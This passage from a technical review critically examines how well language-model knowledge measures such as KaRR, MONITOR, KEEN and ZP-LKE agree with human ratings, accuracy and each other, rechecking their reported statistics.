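| LAMA, top ten answers | 0.08 | 65.81% | 0.23 | 100 |
| ParaRel, every template correct | 0.22 | 69.15% | 0.02 | 50 |
| K-Prompts (averaged probability) | 0.32 | 78.00% | 0.03 | 24 |
| KaRR | 0.43 | 95.18% | 0.03 | 14 |

KaRR has the highest tau, at 0.43. If there are no ties, it puts 71.5% of pairs in the right order, compared with 66% for K-Prompts. K-Prompts uses the same aliases and templates as KaRR, so this difference of about 5.5 percentage points is the best indication of what the baselines and prompt weights add.

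The comparison with LAMA and ParaRel is less fair, because these methods give only yes-or-no answers, so most pairs of facts are tied. Suppose a method accepts the 10% of facts with the highest human scores. It puts no pair in the wrong order, but 82% of pairs are ties, so its tau is 0.18 by the formula above. A common variant that adjusts for ties would give 0.42, still just below KaRR's 0.43. (Ties in the human scores would change both figures.) The paper doesn't specify which variant it used. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found similar problems with using tau to judge scores for machine translation, and showed that some methods of handling ties can be gamed.

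Some of the gap between KaRR and LAMA also comes from LAMA's poor templates. The template "[X] was born in" mostly led GPT2-XL to produce dates, and "[X] is a" always led to an article or another function word. The people who wrote prompts for the human ratings had removed such problems, but the LAMA test still contained them.

### A p-value that doesn't fit

The p-value for KaRR is the probability of a tau at least this far from zero if KaRR and the human scores were unrelated. In that case, tau would vary around zero with a standard error of about:

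$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

For 410 independent facts, the standard error of Kendall's tau is 0.033 if there is no correlation. A tau of 0.43 is 13 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻³⁸. The paper reports a p-value of 0.03.

The facts aren't independent, since those from the same relation share templates and types of answer, but that doesn't fully explain the reported p-value. Even if each of the 41 relations counted as a single observation, the p-value would be below 0.0001. The reported value fits about 14 observations. Dong and colleagues describe the correlation as one between scores for individual facts, but no single number of facts explains all five p-values. For example, ParaRel has a lower p-value than KaRR even though its tau is only half as large. The p-values are either wrong or come from a calculation that the paper doesn't describe.

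If the test used 410 independent facts, the 95% interval for KaRR's tau would be about 0.38 to 0.48, which excludes the 0.32 of K-Prompts. If it used only 14, the interval would be about 0.05 to 0.70, which includes the results of all four other methods. KaRR probably ranks facts better than chance, but its lead over a plain average of probabilities is uncertain until someone repeats the analysis.

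### Recall without precision

We can't interpret the recall of 95.18% on its own, because a method that called every fact unknown would have a recall of 100%. We also need the precision, which is the share of facts called unknown that people also judged to be unreliably known, but the paper doesn't report it.

Suppose people judged 340 of the 410 facts to be unreliably known and 70 to be reliably known. KaRR's recall of 95% means that it flagged 324 of the 340, regardless of how many of the other 70 it flagged. If it flagged 16 of the 70, its precision was 95% and it correctly accepted the remaining 54. If it flagged all 70, its precision was still 82%, but people had judged every fact it accepted to be unreliably known.

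The better case is more likely. With its threshold of 22, KaRR accepts the same share of facts as people did in the sample of 200, and when those shares are equal, precision and recall are equal too. Precision on the 410 facts may therefore also have been around 95%, depending on how well the threshold carried over from the 200 facts to the 410. Dong and colleagues don't say whether the 200 facts were among the 410. If so, they partly fitted the threshold to the facts they used to test it.

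A high recall is also easy to reach when most facts are unknown. In the example, flagging 340 facts at random would give a recall of 83%. GPT2-XL passed KaRR's threshold on only 12.3% of the 10,691 facts in the full test, so the example may be close to realistic.

ParaRel's reported recall is 14 points lower than LAMA's, but it should be at least as high. ParaRel's strict score requires a correct answer with every template, including LAMA's, so it should accept no fact that LAMA's top-answer test rejects. Dong and colleagues had to adapt both tests for a model that writes from left to right, and may have used different templates for each, which could explain the gap.

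All the human ratings are for GPT2-XL, the model used to set the threshold. Dong and colleagues used this threshold to draw conclusions about 19 other models. For example, they suggest that instruction tuning may have made the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA less reliable, because it scored 13.9 while its tuned version, Alpaca, scored 8.2. But the tuning may only have made the same threshold harder to meet. Human ratings of Alpaca's answers could have distinguished these explanations. Dong and colleagues estimate that rating 100 facts takes each person about four hours.

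### Stability across templates

Dong and colleagues next tested whether KaRR changes when the wording changes. They took 4,100 facts, with three ParaRel templates for each, and used every method to score GPT2-XL once per template. They then measured how much each method's three scores varied.

| Method | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, top answer | 1.37 | 1.90 |
| LAMA, top ten answers | 2.27 | 5.14 |
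| ParaRel | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| K-Prompts | 5.47 | 2.34 |
| KaRR | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The variance should be the square of the standard deviation. The two numbers for K-Prompts are evidently swapped, because 2.34 squared is 5.48, so its standard deviation should be 2.34 rather than the printed 5.48. ParaRel's numbers don't match either, since a variance of 0.77 would give a standard deviation of 0.88.

KaRR varied least, but its lead over ParaRel is too small to mean much. If each standard deviation comes from three scores, as the description suggests, the 95% interval for KaRR's standard deviation is about 0.4 to 5.2. It is also unclear what the ParaRel row measures. With only one template at a time, an answer that is correct is also correct with every template, so ParaRel and LAMA's top-answer test should have given the same result.

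The table understates KaRR's stability in another respect, because scores close to zero have little room to vary and KaRR's scores are higher than most of the others. In the false-fact test below, which used some of the same relations, KaRR accepted 16.9% of the true facts and LAMA's top-answer test accepted 3.8%. KaRR's standard deviation is about 5% of its acceptance rate for true facts, compared with 36% for LAMA and about 30% for ParaRel and K-Prompts.

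But the test covers only the total score, which can stay the same while the verdicts on individual facts change. Dong and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

### False facts

To test whether KaRR counts guesses as knowledge, Dong and colleagues made up false facts. They gave GPT2-XL templates without a subject and recorded its top five answers, such as "America" for a birthplace. For each of the 14 relations with suitable answers, they took 100 true facts and replaced the correct object with one of those answers that was wrong for the subject.

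The table shows the percentage of false facts that each method accepted as known. We worked out the second column, the percentage of true facts accepted, from the difference between the two percentages, which the paper also gives.

| Method | False facts accepted | True facts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, top answer | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| LAMA, top ten answers | 64.29 | 16.98 |
| ParaRel | 2.66 | 3.17 |
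| K-Prompts | 0.00 | 7.54 |
| KaRR | 1.94 | 16.88 |

LAMA's top-answer test accepted true and false facts equally often, so it did not measure GPT2-XL's knowledge of these relations. With the top ten answers, it accepted almost four times as many false facts as true ones, mostly because the false answers were among the five the model ranked highest for the template alone. They often stayed in the top ten after the researchers added a subject.

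K-Prompts accepted no false facts. KaRR accepted some, but it also accepted more than twice as many true facts. On a list with equal numbers of true and false facts, about one in ten of the facts KaRR accepted would be false. K-Prompts is therefore the better choice here for someone who wants to use only facts the model really knows, while KaRR is better for finding as much knowledge as possible. But the difference may come from the thresholds alone. A fairer test of which method better separates true facts from false ones would be to raise KaRR's threshold until it accepts no false facts, then count the true facts it still accepts.

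The test also suits KaRR because the false answers are ones that the template makes likely for any subject, and KaRR corrects for this by dividing by the answer's average probability over other subjects. A harder test would use false answers connected with the subject, such as Paris as the birthplace of Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw but spent most of her life in Paris, or answers that a name suggests, as in the Jean Marais example. KaRR's baselines give less protection against such errors, so its error rate for false facts in general is probably higher than 1.94%.

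### MONITOR and accuracy

Wang and colleagues checked MONITOR against the accuracy of the same 12 models and used no human ratings. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Across all 20 relations, the correlation between MONITOR and average accuracy was −0.846. It is negative because a lower MONITOR score is better. For individual relations, the correlation ranged from −0.47 for a person's field of work to −0.95 for a musician's record label.

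For the relation "languages spoken, written or signed", they also compared MONITOR with the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across prompts. The correlation was 0.754, so models with better MONITOR scores tended to have steadier accuracy.

Twelve models are few for estimating a correlation. The usual 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

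$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Converting the results back gives intervals of about −0.96 to −0.53 for average accuracy and 0.32 to 0.93 for the spread of accuracy. Both exclude zero, but the second ranges from a weak relationship to a very strong one. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the models are not independent. Four are BLOOMZ models of different sizes, and two are versions of Vicuna.

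Even a precise correlation with accuracy would be weak support for MONITOR, which is meant to measure something that accuracy misses. If the correlation were perfect, MONITOR would rank models exactly as accuracy does, and there would be no reason to compute it. The correlation is −0.846, so the two scores share about 72% of their variance (the square of the correlation). The other 28% could be noise or information about reliability. To tell which, we would need to check whether it predicts something else, such as errors on new wordings.

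WizardLM-13b and Vicuna-7b show the problem. MONITOR rates Vicuna-7b as more reliable, 0.504 to 0.560, but WizardLM-13b has the higher accuracy on average, with the best prompts and with the worst prompts. The gap between its best and worst results is also smaller:

| Model | MONITOR | Average accuracy | Best prompts | Worst prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-13b | 0.560 | 51.5% | 66.0% | 33.1% |
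| Vicuna-7b | 0.504 | 38.2% | 59.7% | 18.4% |
| LLaMa-30b-instruct | 0.479 | 50.8% | 71.2% | 30.5% |
| OPT-2b7 | 0.637 | 25.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% |

It is hard to see in what sense a user could rely more on Vicuna-7b.

The correlation with the spread of accuracy is better evidence, since MONITOR is meant to measure stability. This correlation also isn't just a side effect of accuracy. On the languages relation, a model's accuracy on the basic prompt correlates at only −0.40 with the spread, and adjusting for this accuracy leaves MONITOR's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.77. But models with similar MONITOR scores can still differ greatly in stability. On the same relation, WizardLM-13b and Vicuna-7b score 0.425 and 0.427, while the standard deviations of their accuracy are 9.0 and 27.6 points.

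Wang and colleagues report this analysis for only one of the 20 relations. The rest can be roughly checked using their overall results, which give each model's accuracy with the best and worst prompts, apparently averaged over the relations. The gap between these accuracies has a correlation of −0.79 with MONITOR, where lower is better, so models with better scores tend to have larger gaps. LLaMa-30b-instruct has the best score of all 12 models, but its accuracy is 40.7 points lower with the worst prompts than with the best, compared with 25.8 points for OPT-2b7.

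This is partly because a weak model has less accuracy to lose. OPT-2b7 starts from 37.1%, so it couldn't lose 40.7 points. If we instead divide each model's accuracy with the worst prompts by its accuracy with the best, the correlation is −0.44, which is in the direction Wang and colleagues would expect. But with 12 models, it could easily be due to chance. Whether a better MONITOR score means steadier accuracy therefore depends on the relation and on how we measure steadiness.

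The accuracy and MONITOR scores come from the same kinds of prompts. A misleading word that lowers the probability of the correct answer makes the MONITOR score worse and often lowers accuracy too. A stricter test would compute MONITOR with one set of wordings and misleading words and measure accuracy with another. Wang and colleagues came closest to this when they recalculated MONITOR for the relation "developer" with four wordings instead of seven. The models' scores hardly changed and their order stayed the same. However, the four wordings came from the original seven, and using fewer wordings affects only one of MONITOR's two distances, so this shows less than a test on new prompts would.

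### KEEN's predictions for new entities

A measure called KEEN, short for Knowledge Estimation of ENtities, has been through a stronger test. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used it to predict how many questions about an entity a model would answer correctly. The model receives only the text "This document describes" followed by the entity's name. KEEN takes the hidden states at the end of the name from three layers, about three quarters of the way through the model, and averages them into a list of numbers z. The prediction is:

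$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

Here θ is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Gottesman and Geva trained the weights on some entities and tested the predictions on others. They had 3,472 entities, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and kept a fifth, about 690, for the final test.

For six models, the correlation between KEEN's predicted accuracy and actual accuracy was 0.58 to 0.68. An entity's popularity, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page, had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.25 to 0.32, so KEEN's predictions reflect more than popularity. KEEN's correlations are lower than MONITOR's 0.846, but they are better evidence, because Gottesman and Geva made each prediction before the model answered any questions, for an entity that they hadn't used in training, and compared the result with a simple alternative. They tested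 so many entities that the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.60 is only about 0.55 to 0.65. Accuracy on five questions is noisy, which limits how high the correlation can be. MONITOR's comparison averages over thousands of facts for each model, which removes most of that noise.

KEEN also worked on a different task. Gottesman and Geva had two models write biographies and used FActScore, an automatic method, to measure the share of correct claims. KEEN's predictions correlated with this share at 0.66 to 0.77 when the researchers trained it on biographies, and at 0.60 to 0.62 when they trained it only on the short questions. The second result suggests that KEEN's score reflects more than the format of those questions.

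In a further test, Gottesman and Geva changed LLaMA2-7B's knowledge by training it on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. Its accuracy on these entities rose by an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and KEEN's predictions rose by 0.18. But its accuracy on other entities fell, and KEEN's predictions mostly did not reflect this. For 85 entities that they picked because of this mismatch, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the prediction rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

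They then took the model's hidden states for these entities from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the model, skipping most of the later layers. Accuracy returned almost to its original level. The facts were apparently still stored, but the retrained later layers kept the model from producing them. In the WikiProfile study's terms, KEEN had measured encoding when it was meant to predict recall, so it would have misled someone who wanted to know whether the retrained model would answer correctly.

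KEEN can't replace KaRR or MONITOR, because it gives one score for an entity and none for individual facts. It might predict that a model will be right about Napoleon 55% of the time, but not whether the model knows which military academy he attended. It is also lenient, because it gives the model credit for a fact if the model answers at least one version of the question correctly. A high score can therefore include facts that the model would get wrong in most wordings. The same test design would suit the other two measures, though. Researchers could compute KaRR or MONITOR for each fact with one set of templates, ask about the same facts in new wordings, and check whether the score predicts the errors better than the plain answer probability does.

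## How far different measures agree

Different measures often disagree about individual questions, though two measures that both capture reliable knowledge should mostly agree on which facts a model knows and which models know more. KaRR, MONITOR and ZP-LKE (which replaces the question with a list of examples) also lead to conflicting conclusions about instruction tuning and about which models know most.

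### Six methods and four harmless changes

In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for classifying questions as known or unknown to a model. They tested open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

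| Method | Rejects a question if |
|---|---|
| Token probability | the model gives its own answer a probability below a threshold |
| Stated confidence | the model states a confidence below a threshold |
| Classifier | a classifier trained on hidden states predicts that the model doesn't know the answer |
| Self-reflection | the model judges its own answer to be false |
| More information | the model says that it needs more information |
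| None of the above | the model picks this extra option |

The researchers used 1,000 questions from each set to choose thresholds and train the classifier, and another 1,000 for the test. They then changed the prompts in four ways that shouldn't affect what a model knows. They inserted spaces, put a typo in one word, shuffled the answer options, or added an easy solved example, such as "What is 2+2?"

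Let A₁ and A₂ be the sets of questions that a method accepts with two versions of the prompt, and R₁ and R₂ the sets that it rejects. The overlap of each pair is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{acc}} = \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1 \cup A_2|} \qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{rej}} = \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|}$$

The main score for a single method is the harmonic mean of these overlaps. To compare different methods, Zhao and colleagues use decision consistency, the share of questions that get the same verdict.

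### What the 40% and 7% figures mean

According to the abstract, shuffling the options can reduce agreement within one method to around 40%. This figure is for token probability with Mistral-7B on MMLU. The published figures imply that of 1,000 questions, the method accepted about 652 with both orders, rejected 96 with both, and changed its verdict on 252. Of the questions it accepted with at least one order, it therefore accepted 72% with both, and the equivalent share for rejected questions is 28%. The reported 40% is the harmonic mean of these two shares, while the verdicts matched on 75% of all the questions.

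But 75% isn't good either, since the verdicts would match on about 65% of the questions if the method rejected 22% at random each time. Some other combinations did worse. Shuffling lowered the harmonic mean to 0.31 for stated confidence with Llama-3.1-8B, and to 0.27 for "none of the above" with OLMo-2-7B. The solved example had the largest effect. In the "more information" method, the example ended with the response that no more information was needed, and the models seem to have copied that response. Mistral's harmonic mean was 0.74 with extra spaces but only 0.04 with the example.

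Zhao and colleagues attribute these changes to the methods rather than the models. When the options are shuffled, though, some of the change can come from the model. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) points out that a model that prefers the letter A will appear to know the answers to questions where A is correct. Moving the correct answer to C may then change the model's response, and a method whose result changes with the response is working as intended.

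To separate the two causes, we would need to know how often the model chose the same answer both times. Zhao and colleagues report this, but the figures look unreliable. With token probability as the measure and the options shuffled, OLMo-2-7B gave the same answer to only 10% of the questions accepted both times, while random choices would match 25% of the time. The calculation may have compared the letters of the answers instead of their text, in which case a model that always chose the correct answer would be counted as changing its answer whenever shuffling moved it to a different letter.

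The lowest agreement between methods was 7%, for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag. One pair with this result was the classifier and "more information". Judging by their other figures, the classifier accepted about 2% of the questions and "more information" about 94%. Two unrelated methods with these rates would agree on about 8% of questions, so agreement was low mostly because one method rejected almost everything and the other accepted almost everything.

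High agreement can be equally misleading. The "none of the above" and "more information" methods agreed most often, on 62 to 89% of questions depending on the model and dataset. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two methods use related signals. But with Mistral on MMLU, the methods accepted roughly 94% and 84% of questions, so they would agree on about 80% by chance.

Thresholds cause part of the problem. The usual procedure sometimes set them as high as 0.98, which rejects nearly everything, or as low as 0.01. When Zhao and colleagues replaced these extreme values with 0.5, the harmonic mean for stated confidence on HellaSwag with shuffled options rose from 0.05 to 0.48. Comparing how the methods rank the questions would avoid the need for thresholds.

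An overall score can stay the same even when a method rejects different questions. For self-reflection with Mistral on MMLU, a standard measure of how well a method identifies unknown questions stayed at 0.50 after the spaces, typos and shuffling. But the harmonic mean with shuffled options was 0.46, so shuffling changed many of the questions the method rejected. Dong and colleagues' test of KaRR across templates has the same limitation.

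### How much carries over to facts written as triples

Some of the six methods closely resemble the triple-based scores. Token probability is similar to K-Prompts, and the classifier is like the one Gekhman and colleagues used to look for hidden knowledge. Kissling and colleagues apply confidence estimates directly to triples and add words such as "certainly" and "possibly" to the templates.

But the 40% and 7% figures don't show how far KaRR and MONITOR would agree. Zhao and colleagues' methods have to judge a test question without the correct answer, while KaRR and MONITOR measure the probability of the correct answer. KaRR and MONITOR also have no options to shuffle, and many MMLU and HellaSwag questions require reasoning or common sense.

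Disagreement may also be smaller on some factual tests. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found a negligible gap between models' answers and a classifier's predictions on some knowledge benchmarks. On six benchmarks where the gap was large, adjusting the models' internal states raised agreement by up to 22.2 percentage points.

Neither Dong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran KaRR and MONITOR on the same facts. Their main results share only two models, Vicuna-13B and WizardLM-13B. Vicuna scores better on both metrics, with 19.50 to WizardLM's 16.90 on KaRR and 0.484 to 0.560 on MONITOR, where lower is better. (Dong and colleagues' appendix names the 7B version of Vicuna, which also scores better than WizardLM on MONITOR.) This is weak evidence that the metrics agree, because two unrelated metrics would rank a single pair the same way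 half the time. WizardLM was the more accurate of the two models in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### Confidence in one fact across many wordings

In an earlier study, *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast between stable totals and unstable individual results. They turned facts from LAMA into true statements and made false ones by swapping the object, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". They then tested several ways of estimating the confidence of eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families. A classifier on hidden states best separated true statements from false ones.

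They then paraphrased each statement about eight times. The classifier's overall performance hardly changed, and neither did its estimates for many of the facts. For other facts, the estimated probability that the statement was true had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 across wordings. That is about the largest possible for a probability, and it means the classifier rated the fact almost certainly true in half the wordings and almost certainly false in the other half.

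Mahaut and colleagues conclude that models don't always store facts independently of their wording. But they trained the classifier only on the original statements, so it may cause part of the variation, although it transferred well to other languages. For the models with at least 40 billion parameters, its estimates for English, French and Polish versions of the same facts had correlations above 0.7.

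*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that a model's stated confidence depends on how researchers ask for it. The average robustness score for stated confidence was 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer, but 0.913 when they reworded the request for a confidence rating. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows that confidence estimates work best when missing knowledge is the only reason for uncertainty. They do worse on questions with several valid answers, like the earlier one about headache drugs. We should therefore expect measures to agree less on relations such as "occupation", which can have several correct answers, than on relations with only one.

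### Conflicting results on instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on requests and suitable responses. Its apparent effect on factual knowledge depends on the measure and on the models:

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaRR | LLaMA-13B: 13.86 | Alpaca-13B: 8.24 | worse |
| KaRR | LLaMA-13B: 13.86 | Vicuna-13B: 19.50 | better |
| ZP-LKE, choice among 100 | LLaMA-13B: 77.0% | Vicuna-13B: 73.5% | worse |
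| MONITOR, languages a person uses (lower is better) | BLOOM-7b1: 0.813 | BLOOMZ-7b1: 0.471 | better |

The drop on ZP-LKE is typical. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, which introduced ZP-LKE, 12 of 13 tuned models scored lower than their base models. Gemma-7B dropped the most, from 74.9% to 51.1%. Only a version of Mixtral improved, from 83.2% to 83.5%.

Prompt format probably explains much of the conflict between ZP-LKE and MONITOR. MONITOR's prompts are questions, which instruction tuning trains a model to answer. On the languages relation, the untuned BLOOM had an average accuracy of 14.0%, but it reached 55.8% with its best prompt, close to the 58.9% average of BLOOMZ, its instruction-tuned version. Unless that prompt contained the answer, BLOOM must have stored many of these facts and failed to produce them in response to most questions. ZP-LKE gives the model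 a bare list of names and answers, which looks more like the web text a base model is trained on than the conversations used for tuning. A tuned model may score lower on ZP-LKE because it has become worse at continuing lists, even if it has lost no facts.

MONITOR's result also depends on dividing by the primary anchor, the probability of the correct answer when the prompt already contains it. Tuning raised the average anchor from 0.137 for BLOOM to 0.541 for BLOOMZ. Multiplying each score by its anchor gives the average distance the probability moved, which is 0.11 for BLOOM and 0.25 for BLOOMZ. The tuned model's probabilities moved more than twice as far, but it gets the better score because the movement is smaller relative to its anchor. This is a defensible way to compare them, since a probability of 0.137 can't fall by 0.25, but it isn't evidence that tuning made the probabilities steadier.

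Format is a less likely explanation for why KaRR and ZP-LKE disagree about Vicuna, because neither measure uses questions. KaRR's prompts are unfinished sentences. A more likely reason is that KaRR compares the correct answer's probability with that same answer's probability in other prompts, while ZP-LKE compares it with the probabilities of other answers. Suppose tuning raises the correct answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 and a wrong answer's from 0.01 to 0.10. If the correct answer's probabilities in other prompts stay the same, its KaRR score doubles, but it fails ZP-LKE's test because the wrong answer is now more probable.

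Dong and colleagues suggest that Vicuna improved because its tuning data came from a more knowledgeable model. That doesn't explain Alpaca's decline, because its developers also used responses from a stronger OpenAI model. It is unclear which size of Vicuna Dong and colleagues tested, but the results conflict either way. If they tested the 7B version, the proper comparison is LLaMA-7B at 12.37, which makes the gain larger. On ZP-LKE, the 7B Vicuna scored slightly below its base model, at 69.3% compared with 69.9%.

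Tuning can also change how well a measure works. Mahaut and colleagues found that methods based on asking a model whether a statement is true always worked better on tuned models. A base model can do badly on such a test because it doesn't follow the instructions.

### What KaRR's combined score hides

KaRR combines two ratios, one for the relation and one for the subject. The table shows the percentage of facts that passed the threshold with the combined score and with each ratio alone, for each of the 20 models that Dong and colleagues tested.

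| Model | Parameters (billions) | KaRR | Relation ratio | Subject ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 175 | 23.06 | 42.31 | 19.89 |
| LLaMA2 | 65 | 19.71 | 45.78 | 10.13 |
| Vicuna | 13 | 19.50 | 49.83 | 8.34 |
| WizardLM | 13 | 16.90 | 50.24 | 1.13 |
| Dolly | 12 | 15.60 | 39.88 | 11.35 |
| LLaMA | 65 | 14.56 | 44.80 | 6.98 |
| LLaMA | 13 | 13.86 | 45.36 | 6.02 |
| GPT-NEO | 2.65 | 13.44 | 29.15 | 12.97 |
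| LLaMA | 7 | 12.37 | 44.67 | 5.30 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.56 | 12.27 | 30.38 | 12.12 |
| Moss | 16 | 11.20 | 27.01 | 12.83 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 | 10.58 | 36.67 | 6.30 |
| GPT | 0.12 | 9.57 | 31.90 | 4.30 |
| T5-3B | 3 | 9.52 | 23.04 | 3.59 |
| Alpaca | 13 | 8.24 | 31.50 | 3.77 |
| Falcon | 7 | 7.97 | 23.73 | 10.44 |
| BLOOM | 7 | 7.72 | 33.42 | 6.58 |
| XLNet | 0.12 | 5.86 | 37.78 | 0.25 |
| GLM | 10 | 5.59 | 24.05 | 5.12 |
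| T5-large | 0.74 | 3.22 | 6.82 | 4.61 |

WizardLM has the fourth-highest KaRR score and the second-lowest subject score. Only 1.13% of the facts had a subject ratio above 22, but 16.90% had a combined score above 22. So for at least 93% of the facts that WizardLM "knows", the subject ratio was not above 22, and a high relation ratio raised the combined score above it. If both ratios had to be above 22, WizardLM's score would be at most 1.13.

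WizardLM, a tuned version of LLaMA, has a KaRR score 3 points higher than LLaMA-13B's. But its relation score rose from 45.36 to 50.24 while its subject score fell from 6.02 to 1.13. The tuned model may have become better at giving the right type of answer and less sensitive to which person or place the prompt names. The results for Vicuna and Alpaca are easier to interpret, because Vicuna's relation and subject scores both rose and Alpaca's both fell.

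A model can know a fact and still have a low subject ratio, because the ratio can't exceed 22 if the model gives the answer a probability above about 4.5% for other subjects. But this limit also applies to the other models, and most of them have far higher subject scores. The test with false facts offers little reassurance about WizardLM, because Dong and colleagues ran it only on GPT2-XL, whose two ratios are much closer together.

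### Model size

Both KaRR and ZP-LKE give larger LLaMA models higher scores. The KaRR score rises from 12.37 at 7 billion parameters to 13.86 at 13 billion and 14.56 at 65 billion. The ZP-LKE score rises from 69.9% at 7 billion to 83.6% at 65 billion. Dong and colleagues say that models with the same architecture follow a "scaling law", but the KaRR score rises by only 2.2 points with nine times as many parameters. Across different families, size predicts KaRR scores poorly. GPT, with 0.12 billion parameters, scores higher than Falcon with 7 billion and GLM with 10 billion.

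KaRR and ZP-LKE disagree most about Meta's OPT models. OPT-175B has the best KaRR score, but OPT-30B, the largest version in the ZP-LKE comparison, scored only 58.8% there, well below LLaMA-7B. The difference in size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. OPT's ZP-LKE accuracy rose from 43.0% at 0.125 billion parameters to 58.8% at 30 billion, and at the same rate per tenfold increase in size, it would reach only about 64% at 175 billion. Dong and colleagues ran OPT-175B with different software from the other 19 models, so a technical difference may have contributed to its high KaRR score.

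In the ZP-LKE results for 49 models, larger models usually know more than smaller ones in the same family, though this is less consistent for OPT. However, the method may overstate how much small models know. Publication dates were among the three easiest relations for almost all the base models, even those with under 200 million parameters. Average accuracy was 99% on publication dates but 67% on birth dates. Such small models are unlikely to have memorised so many publication dates, so they may have been able to guess some from the options or the subjects' names.

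The ZP-LKE paper also reports that larger models often lack facts that smaller ones know. For example, it reports that LLaMA-65B knows only 76.9% of the facts that LLaMA-7B knows. That would be odd, because LLaMA-65B gets 83.6% of all facts right and should do better on those that a smaller model can answer. The same problem appears in all six model families for which the paper gives this figure. The researchers may have divided by the number of facts the larger model knows instead of the number the smaller one knows. If so, LLaMA-65B knows about 92% of LLaMA-7B's facts, and there is much less evidence that larger models lack facts that smaller ones know.

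The KaRR and MONITOR results cover no models released after 2023, and a search of preprints posted since January 2025 found no KaRR scores for newer models. The closest recent evidence on size is WikiProfile's comparison of two Gemma 3 models. The larger model stored far more facts, but the two models failed to recall similar shares of all the facts tested.
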